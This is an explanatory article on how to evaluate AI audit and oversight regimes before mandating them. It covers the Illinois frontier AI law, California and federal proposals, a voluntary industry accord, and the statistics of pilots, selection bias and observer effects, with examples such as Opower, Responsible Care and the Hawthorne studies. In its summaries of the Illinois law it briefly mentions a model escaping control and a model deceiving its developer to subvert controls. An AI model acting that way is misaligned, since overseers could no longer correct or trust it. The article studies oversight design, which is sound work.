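# How to evaluate an AI oversight regime before making it mandatory

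## What does an AI oversight regime consist of, and what would it mean for one to work?

An AI oversight regime is an arrangement for checking whether the companies that develop artificial intelligence keep its dangers within agreed limits. This checking is called AI assurance. Someone examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and reports the result to someone who relies on it, such as a regulator, customer or insurer. An audit is assurance by a party outside the organisation. A regime includes the audit, the rules the auditor applies and whatever follows from the auditor's report. Governments can leave a regime voluntary or impose a mandate, a legal duty that applies to every organisation in a defined class. Before deciding on a mandate, they can run a pilot, a limited trial of the regime.

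Mandates for AI audits are new. Illinois became the first American state to adopt one for the developers of the most powerful models when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). No company has to hire an auditor under that law before 2028, so the audits it requires have no track record yet. Whether such audits make anyone safer is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people mean several different things when they say that a regime "works".

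### The parts of a regime

An oversight regime has five parts: a standard, an assessor, access, a report and a consequence. The assessor compares the company with the standard, using the documents, systems and people it has access to. The report presents the findings to its readers, and the consequence is what happens to the company because of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains all five.

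The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", which must meet two criteria. First, it must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (printed as "1026" in the official text, without the superscript). Fine-tuning and later modifications count towards that total. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Few companies are likely to meet both criteria. A developer that meets the first but not the second is exempt from the audit, but must still publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state.

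Each developer largely sets its own standard. From 1 January 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The Act sets no required level for any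 of the ten. The auditor checks compliance with this section of the Act, which includes the duty to follow the framework. A company that wrote a lax framework and followed it could therefore receive a clean report.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason not to annoy the client.

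Auditors have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may insist that they read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not specify whether auditors may run tests on a model or interview staff. Read broadly, "materials" might include a model, but that will have to be settled in the first audits.

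The auditor's report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations, the state of internal controls, and the method of the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, and must describe and justify them. The two state offices have a right only to a redacted version, even on request.

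Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company violates the Act if it skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework, so an auditor's finding could lead to a lawsuit. But the Act does not expressly require companies to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

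### How an audit could prevent an injury

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before every release, whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but a hurried team skips the test for a modified version. An outside audit could reduce harm here in four steps. The auditor finds the omission, then reports it to someone with the power to act. The company runs the skipped test and adds the safeguards that the results show are needed. Those safeguards then stop an attack that would otherwise have happened.

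Any of the four steps can fail. The auditor will not find the omission if the framework never committed the developer to the test, if the auditor did not have the release records, or if nobody on the audit team would recognise a gap in a biological evaluation. A finding may also not reach its reader, because the auditor judges it immaterial or the developer redacts the relevant paragraph. The company may read the report and change nothing, or act too late, since an annual audit can easily describe a model that has been on the market for months. Even a real repair may prevent no harm. The new test may measure the wrong thing, the fault may have been a missing signature that endangered nobody, or the attacker may switch to another company's model.

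Some invented numbers give a sense of how such losses add up. Say that the standard covers 70 per cent of the dangerous faults, that auditors find half of those, that 90 per cent of the findings reach a reader who can act, that companies fix 60 per cent of these in time, and that half of the fixes would prevent the harm. The share of harmful faults that the regime neutralises is

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.09,

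or about one in eleven. None of the steps looks disastrous taken singly. Perfect reporting would raise the result only to about 0.11, while perfect detection would double it to 0.19, so it matters a good deal which link an evaluation examines. (The sum treats each figure as a rate among the faults that survived the step before, and it treats all faults as equally harmful. If the worst faults are also the best hidden, the true figure is lower.)

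Audits can also work without finding anything. A company that expects an auditor in March may run its missing tests in February, so the auditor finds nothing wrong even though the regime has worked. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of success, since a low count could mean either that companies are careful or that auditors cannot detect problems. Audits can reduce safety too. A clean report may make customers less watchful than they should be, and engineers who spend a month assembling documents do not spend it on safety. Reasoning alone does not settle whether the total effect is large, negligible or harmful.

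Legislators can try to strengthen particular links. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would create licensed "independent verification organisations" to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation, unless it could show that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier could therefore lose its licence by keeping quiet about a fault. The threat might not be credible if there were only a few qualified verifiers, since revoking one licence might leave several developers without anyone to assess them.

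### Where mandates stood in December 2026

Of the American measures described here, only the Illinois Act requires developers to undergo audits. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with the state before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), another law-firm note, groups the Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which share its definitions and structure, and calls the audit the most notable addition.

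California has so far built the supply side of an AI audit market. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria, by 1 January 2028, for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says that the law does not require any developer to undergo an audit, and that an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm. The second law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state law. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and described the California laws as a first step towards audit requirements.

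Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing outside AI auditors and recommend legislation, but doesn't require any audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than the Illinois law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed verifier. The verifier would have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic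 risk, and refer any imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, and the summary names the Illinois law as a target. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee after its referral on 23 July 2026.

Finally, the White House and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Deadlines followed in December. By the 31st, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal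 standards in place and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*).

### The counterfactual and the treatment effect

To claim that any of these arrangements reduces harm is to make a comparison with something nobody can observe. Statisticians write the comparison in a notation that Jerzy Neyman devised for farm experiments in the 1920s and Donald Rubin later extended to studies without random assignment. Take a company *i* and a fixed period, say the year 2028. Let Yᵢ(1) be the harm that the company's systems cause in that year if the regime covers it, and Yᵢ(0) the harm that the same systems cause in the same year if it does not. These are the company's two potential outcomes. The treatment effect for the company is

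τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

and a negative number means that the regime prevented harm.

A researcher can't observe the same company in 2028 both with and without the regime. If Dᵢ is 1 for a company under the regime and 0 for a company outside it, the recorded harm is Yᵢ = DᵢYᵢ(1) + (1 − Dᵢ)Yᵢ(0), which is only one of the two potential outcomes. For a company under the regime, the missing Yᵢ(0) is the counterfactual, meaning the harm that would have occurred at the same company over the same period without the regime. Every evaluation method estimates that missing number from other companies or other times.

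In AI, last year's incident count is a bad estimate of how many incidents there would have been this year without oversight, because use of the products can change so much in a year. Suppose a company's products cause 10 incidents in the year before audits begin and 14 in the year after. The audits seem to have failed. But if use of the products doubled in that time, and the company would have had 20 incidents without audits, the treatment effect is 14 − 20 = −6. The audits prevented six incidents, even though the total rose. If use had fallen instead, comparing the two years could make a useless regime look effective.

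Evaluators also have to specify what "without the regime" means. If the six signatories keep to the accord, several of the companies that Illinois is likely to cover will have had outside auditors for a year before the state's duty begins. Yᵢ(0) for the Illinois law is then the harm under voluntary auditing, and the law's effect is the change in harm from making auditing compulsory. That effect might be small even if auditing itself greatly reduces harm.

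### The effect on participants and the effect of a mandate

The treatment effect varies from company to company, so an average depends on which companies it includes. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B volunteer for a pilot, C and D stay out, and a mandate would cover all four.

| Company | In the pilot? | Incidents without audits, Y(0) | Incidents with audits, Y(1) | Effect |
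|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| B | Yes | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| C | No | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| D | No | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The average effect is −3 for the two participants, A and B, −1 for the two companies that stayed out, and −2 across all four. A flawless study of the pilot would report −3, which is correct for A and B. But a minister who multiplied that figure by four would expect the mandate to prevent 12 incidents, when the effects in the table add up to 8. In a different example, the pilot could underestimate the mandate's effect, if the careless companies stayed out and had the most to gain.

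Even −2 need not be the effect of the mandate. The table assumes that each company's outcome depends only on whether that company has an audit. Under a mandate every company needs an auditor in the same season, and good auditors may be scarce. Competitors will be living under the same rule as well, which changes what it costs a company to delay a release. The quantity that a government needs is the average, over the whole class, of

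Yᵢ(everyone audited) − Yᵢ(no one audited),

and a study in which only some companies have audits never observes its first term. Getting from the pilot's figure to this one takes further evidence or further assumptions, and an honest evaluation has to state which.

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in the 1950s. A study has internal validity if it gets the effect right for the organisations and period it covered, and external validity if the result holds for other organisations, later periods or a larger scale. The White House accord would have problems with both if it were treated as a pilot. The signatories are due to have an auditor, an internal safety team and a timetable for controls by the same day, with internal standards and, if all goes to plan, a board review a month later. If their safety record then improved, a before-and-after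 comparison would lack internal validity because it could not show which of these measures was responsible. The signatories also chose to sign, so even an accurate estimate of how auditing affected them might not hold for a developer that hires an auditor only because Illinois requires it.

### Was the audit done, was it accurate, did harm fall?

Much of the confusion about whether oversight works comes from treating three questions as one. Each needs different evidence, and a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the next.

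Whether the audit was done is a matter of record. In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, so an outsider with a list of the companies covered can count those that haven't published. The accord's December deadline is only for hiring an auditor, an earlier and easier step than an audit, so by New Year it should be possible to count how many companies have hired one.

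Checking an auditor's accuracy requires someone independent of that auditor to examine the same company again. A government could send another team to repeat part of the work, which evaluators call a backcheck, or plant known faults and count how many the auditor catches. The Illinois Act provides for neither. It does require the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a later reviewer with access could at least compare the auditor's findings with what came to light later. California's registry will accept complaints of misconduct against auditors, and the agency that runs it may investigate. But complaints are a weak test of accuracy, because a company has no motive to complain about a mistakenly clean report and nobody else is in a good position to notice the mistake.

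An oversight regime justifies its expense by reducing harm. Showing that it has done so requires a measure of harm and an estimate of how much would have occurred without the regime. Illinois will collect some of the data. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, and from January 2029 the state agency must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents each year. But three of the Act's four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls. The yearly totals may well be zero, with or without audits. Because the information will be anonymised, outside researchers will also be unable to match a company's incidents to its audit reports.

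Any combination of answers is possible. An industry may complete every audit on time while its auditors miss most of the faults. Accurate auditors may report faults that companies then don't fix. Harm may decrease even when auditors are inaccurate, if companies overestimate them and fix faults before the audit, though that benefit would probably fade as the companies learned how much the auditors miss.

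## Why can a pilot with volunteers mislead about a mandate?

Until a government has a law, it can usually pilot an oversight regime only on companies that agree to take part. If these volunteers differ from the companies that a mandate would cover, the pilot gives a wrong forecast of the mandate's results, an error that evaluators call a selection effect. Volunteers may differ in level (they were already safer or more dangerous than other companies before any audit) or in effect (audits reduce harm more, or less, at their sites than elsewhere). Choosing which volunteers to audit by lottery removes the error caused by a difference in level, but not the error caused by a difference in effect.

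### Safer companies and more responsive companies

Take again the invented companies A and B, which volunteered for audits, and C and D, which stayed out. With audits, A and B have two incidents each. Without audits, C and D have nine and five, or seven on average. Someone who compared the pairs would conclude that audits prevent five incidents per company, when the true average for all four is two. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, splits an error of this sort into its parts. Write V = 1 for a company that volunteers and V = 0 for one that declines, E for an average, τ for the average effect on all companies and τᵥ for the average effect on volunteers. Then

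Comparing volunteers under the regime with non-volunteers outside it can give a misleading estimate of a mandate's average effect, τ. There are two possible sources of error. The regime may affect volunteers differently from the full group the mandate would cover (τᵥ − τ), and volunteers may have had different outcomes from non-volunteers even without the regime (E[Y(0) | V = 1] − E[Y(0) | V = 0]). The measured difference is the sum of the average effect and these two terms, E[Y(1) | V = 1] − E[Y(0) | V = 0] = τ + (τᵥ − τ) + (E[Y(0) | V = 1] − E[Y(0) | V = 0]), where V is 1 for volunteers and 0 for non-volunteers, Y(1) and Y(0) are outcomes with and without the regime, and τᵥ is the average effect on volunteers.

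The term τᵥ − τ is the difference in effect, and the last bracket is the difference in level. For the four companies, the sum is −5 = −2 + (−3 + 2) + (5 − 7). The difference in effect exaggerates the benefit by one incident per company, and the difference in level exaggerates it by two.

Now suppose there are many companies like A and B, and the government draws lots to decide which of them get an audit. Without audits, the audited and unaudited groups would have had about the same number of incidents, so the last bracket drops out. The estimate is −3, which now differs from the true average of −2 only because of the difference in effect. Ahlin points out that repeating the trial does not help, because every repeat again uses willing participants.

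The gap can be large. Suppose that 100 firms cause ten incidents each per year, and that 20 of them volunteer. Audits would cut incidents by 30 per cent at the volunteers and by 5 per cent at the other 80. A perfectly run randomised pilot finds 30 per cent. The mandate delivers

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%,

or 100 incidents prevented instead of the 300 that the pilot seemed to promise. If the volunteers are also the safer firms, the mandate achieves even less, because the weights in this sum are really shares of incidents and not shares of firms. When the 20 volunteers cause only a tenth of the 1,000 incidents, the result is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

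In that last case, simply comparing audited volunteers with the firms that stayed out would be much more misleading. The volunteers would have five incidents each without audits and 3.5 with them, while the other firms would have 11.25, so the audited firms would appear 69 per cent safer. Randomising audits among the volunteers reduces that figure to 30 per cent. Reducing it further, to 7.5 per cent, requires knowing how many incidents the other firms cause and how they would respond to an audit.

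In Ahlin's model, volunteers might respond more strongly because the manager of each site forecasts what a new practice would do there and accepts it if the forecast is good. Ahlin expects this to matter most for "risky" practices, which have a real chance of making things worse. The manager in the model wants the same outcome that the researcher measures, but an AI developer deciding whether to admit an auditor also thinks about its customers, its reputation and release delays. A developer that expects an audit to uncover expensive faults has a reason to decline, and it may be the developer where an audit would prevent the most harm. So we can't tell from theory alone whether volunteers gain more or less than the rest.

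### The Opower trials

The best measurement of this error comes from household electricity. Opower, an American company, mailed households reports that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for reducing it. Electricity companies chose whether to buy the service, and a lottery determined which of their customers received the reports. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) gathered the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 electricity companies. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten trials to try to predict the average saving in the next 101.

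In the first ten sites the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent. Allcott adjusted that figure for measured differences between the early and late households, such as house size and type of heating. One method reweighted the early households to resemble the later ones on average, and its prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high. The other, a regression, was 0.66 points too high. The true average at the later sites was 1.26 per cent, so the predictions were too high by about a third and about a half respectively. In a national programme the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. The regression moved the forecast the wrong way, predicting that savings would rise, because more of the later households had electric heating, which had been associated with larger savings in the early sites.

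Opower is a good case for this question because little else changed between early and late sites. The letters were nearly the same everywhere, most households did not know they were being studied, and only about 0.6 per cent opted out in the first year. Worse delivery, one cause of voltage drop in other programmes, is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall.

Allcott traced the fall to several mechanisms. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to buy the service, and their customers responded more to it. Utilities also tended to start with heavy users, who had more to save, so each later group of customers at the same utility saved on average 0.09 points less than the group before. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until early results were in and states had tightened their conservation requirements, and their customers then saved less. A mandate works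 in a similar way, because it brings in organisations that would not have joined voluntarily.

Starting with heavy users was deliberate, but the differences between early and later utilities were largely unplanned. Opower's founders talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign the first ten, and neither side knew much about where the letters would work best. The utilities' measured characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites. Even the full set of 111 trials came from utilities with favourable characteristics. Adjusting for those characteristics lowered Allcott's forecast of a national programme's first-year savings from $1.80 billion to $1.45 billion.

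AI audits differ from letters about electricity use, so the size of Opower's error can't be used to estimate the error in an AI pilot. The reports also still saved electricity at the later sites, but less than at the earlier ones. The results are not evidence against randomising either. Allcott tried two estimates that ignored the control groups at the first ten sites, and both were far from the experimental figure.

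### Who chooses the participants

Organisers can create the same error by admitting only the best practitioners. In the 1990s a large American trial tested surgery on narrowed neck arteries in patients without symptoms. Its organisers turned away 40 per cent of the surgeons who applied, and later excluded surgeons whose patients did badly. *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations* (Vaganay, 2016) cites a review of 46 sets of surgical results from the five years after the trial, which found that deaths from the operation were eight times as common as in the trial. An AI pilot that used only the most experienced auditors could mislead in the same way, even if the companies taking part were typical.

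To find out whether governments stack their own pilots like this, Vaganay examined 68 employment and welfare pilots that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and its predecessors commissioned in England between 1997 and 2010. The typical pilot ran in about eight of 40 jobcentre districts. Vaganay ranked the districts by how well they moved claimants into work and found that the better ones did not host more pilots, even when the government had already committed to the policy. Vaganay found the same using a second ranking, which accounted for how hard each district's task was but covered only a few years.

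The districts were still not a fair sample. Districts were more likely to host a pilot if they had more benefit claimants, had denser populations, or were in the North or the Midlands. Birmingham and Solihull hosted 26, while Hampshire and the Isle of Wight hosted five. Programmes for lone parents tended to go to places with many lone parents, which may reflect need or the wish for a large sample. District managers could often bid to take part, and seven evaluation reports gave a manager's interest as a reason for choosing a site. An eager manager may get more out of a new programme than the district's ranking would suggest, and Vaganay's data could not show that.

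Readers of the evaluations would have had trouble noticing this, because only 20 of the 68 explained how sites were chosen and only 13 discussed, mostly briefly, whether the sites were representative. The officials who chose the sites worked in policy teams and mainly wanted the reform introduced smoothly. The department's researchers could only advise them. When a parliamentary committee asked for one pilot to include an area typical of London or a northern city, the department replied that the existing areas were representative enough and that adding another would cost too much. Vaganay did not measure how much each programme achieved in each district, so the study shows that the pilots were unrepresentative but not that their results were inflated.

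The tilt towards favourable places is clearer in China. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied experiments since 1980 and found that most took place in favourable localities. The dataset contains 633 experiments by 98 central ministries and commissions, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title. In the working-paper version of the study, more than 80 per cent of the experiments were in more economically developed places. The central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. In a 2022 brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers reported that experiments in favourable sites were substantially more likely to be adopted nationally. So officials who read a pilot's results may not correct for selection even when they picked the sites themselves.

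### When a pilot understates the mandate

Selection can also make a good policy look weak. A company that volunteers for an audit may have run its safety tests for years and have little left to fix. Allcott argues more generally that organisations willing to try new programmes may already have several effective ones, so one more adds little. If the earlier numbers were reversed, audits would cut incidents by 5 per cent at the 20 volunteers and by 30 per cent at the other 80. The pilot would show a 5 per cent cut, and a government might reasonably drop the idea, even though a mandate would have cut incidents by 25 per cent, or by 27.5 per cent if the volunteers caused only a tenth of them.

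Volunteers may also be worse than average. A company with a poor record can join a scheme to look like the other members. Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme in the American chemical industry, is the best-studied case. The industry's trade association set it up in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt more than 100 management practices but chose their own targets, much as Illinois lets AI developers write their own frameworks. They graded their own progress each year, and by the end of the 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

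In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and sector. Companies that polluted more than their sector peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with familiar names. King and Lenox suggest that a dirty company might join because membership offers some protection from critics and regulators, or because a company that has not yet made the cheap and easy improvements has the most to learn from the others. In a pilot, a company that joins for protection may do nothing, while one that joins to learn may improve faster than the average company would.

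On the whole, members' emissions relative to their sector fell more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so they were cautious about saying that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Meanwhile, total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions before and after joining could have credited the programme with part of that fall.

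Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and a different way of dealing with self-selection. They looked for circumstances that push a company towards joining but do not directly change pollution at the plant under study. In an earlier draft, they gave the example of a company under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The pressure may lead the whole company to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Using this method, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline.

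The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. According to their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. When they instead matched members with non-members that looked similar on paper, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affects a company's accidents only by making it join. That assumption may not hold, because a company under such pressure might run all its plants more carefully. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but changing the correction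 for who joined made one more than four times the other.

From 2005 the programme required members to obtain certification from an outside party, which made it much more like an audit regime. King, in an article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, wrote that the more successful schemes often use third parties to check compliance. However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 of the plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. These results suggest that an outside auditor may not fix a weak voluntary scheme,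 but they apply to companies that had chosen to belong. They do not show what compulsory certification would have done at the companies that never joined.

When weak firms volunteer, the two selection errors can have opposite signs. Suppose volunteers average ten incidents without audits and six with them, while an equal number of other firms average eight without and seven with. The true average effect is −2.5. Comparing audited volunteers with unaudited non-volunteers gives 6 − 8 = −2, while a randomised trial among the volunteers gives −4. The simple comparison is closer because its two errors partly cancel. Ahlin works out when this happens, and argues from this that a trial with willing sites need not be a better guide to the whole population than a simple comparison. That is correct, but of limited use to a government, which cannot tell in advance whether the errors will cancel. A trial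 at least gives it a sound estimate for the volunteers, and it can then study the other firms.

### How to learn about the companies that stay out

An evaluator should begin by listing every company the mandate would cover, and record which ones the government approached, what each answered and why. Few pilots publish this. Allcott recounts that in the evaluation of an American job-training programme under a 1982 law, officials approached 200 sites and 16 agreed, so readers at least know that more than nine in ten stayed out. The reasons for declining help show whether the result may be too high or too low. A developer that declines because it already has an outside auditor probably has little to gain from the pilot, while one that declines because it cannot produce its release records may have a great deal to gain. The record should also include companies that join and later refuse to be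 evaluated, which Vaganay notes has happened in Britain.

The evaluator can then try to recruit some of the firms that declined. Allcott compares this with survey researchers' extra efforts to reach people who did not reply. The government could pay the auditor's fee, keep the findings confidential or schedule the audit away from a product launch. Suppose that it picks 16 of the 80 firms that declined in the first example at random, persuades them all and runs a second lottery among them. If audits cut their incidents by 5 per cent, the evaluator can combine that figure with the volunteers' 30 per cent to get the correct figure of 10 per cent. (Offering the inducement itself at random would make this an encouragement design.) If only eight of the 16 agree, the firms still missing are probably the most reluctant, and the 5 per cent may not hold for them. Where there are few companies, as in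 frontier AI, it may be practical to approach them all. A study confined to the six signatories of the White House accord could not make this correction, because it would include no companies that declined.

Evaluators can also reweight the results, so that each type of company counts in proportion to its share of the whole class. Say that the 100 firms consist of 40 large and 60 small ones with equal numbers of incidents, and that 16 large and four small firms volunteer. Audits cut incidents by 35 per cent at the large volunteers and by 10 per cent at the small ones, which averages to the familiar 30. With the weights of the full population, the estimate becomes

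0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%.

This is closer to the true figure of 10 per cent, but still wrong. Reweighting works only if volunteers and non-volunteers of the same size would respond alike, and here they would not. It also requires volunteers of every type, because a group with no volunteers cannot be given more weight. With data from ten sites and half a million households, reweighting hardly improved the Opower forecast. A pilot with five AI developers could correct for very little this way.

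For companies that will not join on any terms, the honest course is to state a range. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach around 1990. Let s be the volunteers' share of all incidents, r the cut that the pilot found among them and q the unknown cut among everyone else. The mandate's effect is then

s × r + (1 − s) × q.

With s = 0.1 and r = 30%, this is 3% + 0.9q. If audits do no harm at the other companies and help them no more than they help the volunteers, q is between 0 and 30 per cent, and the mandate's effect is between 3 and 30 per cent. The bottom of the range falls to −6 per cent if the evaluator thinks audits could raise incidents by as much as 10 per cent at some reluctant companies, say by drawing engineers away from safety work. An evaluator who suspects that the careless companies stayed out has to raise the top. Critics can then see each assumption and replace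 it.

The width of the range depends mainly on s. If the developer whose models cause most of the incidents refuses to take part, the range will be wide however many smaller firms sign up, so persuading that one company may narrow it more than recruiting ten others. A government can also start from the reduction it needs and work out q. If the mandate must cut incidents by at least 8 per cent to justify its cost, q has to be at least (8 − 3) ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. The decision then depends on whether audits would reduce incidents by that much at companies that do not want them.

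## How does being studied change what companies and auditors do?

A pilot could give the wrong answer even if it included every company a mandate would cover, because the companies and auditors would know they were in a pilot. An attention effect is a change in behaviour that comes from being studied and may end when the study ends. People may work harder because researchers are watching or because the scheme is new. Companies in the comparison group may compete with the audited ones or copy them. Companies may also plan for the permanent rule they expect to follow the pilot. Researchers have measured the effect of observation many times, with inconsistent results. The case that companies plan around the next rule rests mainly on theory.

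### Working harder under observation

The effect of being observed is known as the Hawthorne effect, after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in three workrooms and recorded how much the workers produced. In the textbook account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the workers were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and most scholars thought they no longer existed, until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009).

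The textbook account was mostly wrong. Output jumped when the lighting changed, but every change took effect on a Monday, and output jumped just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. The engineers ran the second round of experiments in only one of the three rooms. Output there peaked about 20 per cent above its starting level, but it also rose substantially over the same period in the other two rooms, where experiments had stopped. After allowing for weather, season and long-run trends, Levitt and List found that output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during experiments. That difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and the same month.

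Later studies, mostly in health care, tried to measure the effect directly and usually reported it as an odds ratio. The odds of an action are the number of people who take it divided by the number who don't. The ratio divides the odds with observation by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies and pooled the 14 they could, which gave an overall ratio of 1.17. If half of an unobserved group would do something, that ratio means that about 54 per cent do it when studied. For the eight studies where people knew they were being observed or studied, the ratio was 1.21. For the five randomised trials it was only 1.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.14, which includes no effect.

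A newer review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern. It pooled 15 later studies and got a ratio of 1.41. The ratio was 1.79 in the seven weakest studies and 1.04 in the eight better ones, so much of the apparent effect may come from poor study design. Results also varied widely between studies in both reviews, so an average of this kind can't be subtracted from an AI pilot's result as a standard correction.

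Being observed can greatly change how people do some tasks. For *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (2026), Rahe, Exner and Kruse installed dispensers in a German intensive care unit that recorded every use of hand sanitiser. On ten mornings a student openly watched the staff in two rooms and found that they cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when the guidelines required it. The dispensers recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour during these sessions, against 2.6 in the same rooms on other days. Rahe and colleagues estimated that compliance without an observer was 53 per cent, though it would be about 47 per cent if it fell in proportion to dispenser use. Dispenser use returned to its old level as soon as each session ended. Who is watching may also matter, since a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded compliance of 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit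 over the years.

The nurses and doctors already knew what to do, and doing it took seconds. An AI developer can fill in a release checklist or invite the safety lead to a meeting almost as easily while researchers are present, but it cannot rebuild the security of its model weights just for a week's visit. Pilots are therefore likely to exaggerate improvements in paperwork more than improvements in engineering, though none of these studies covered companies under audit.

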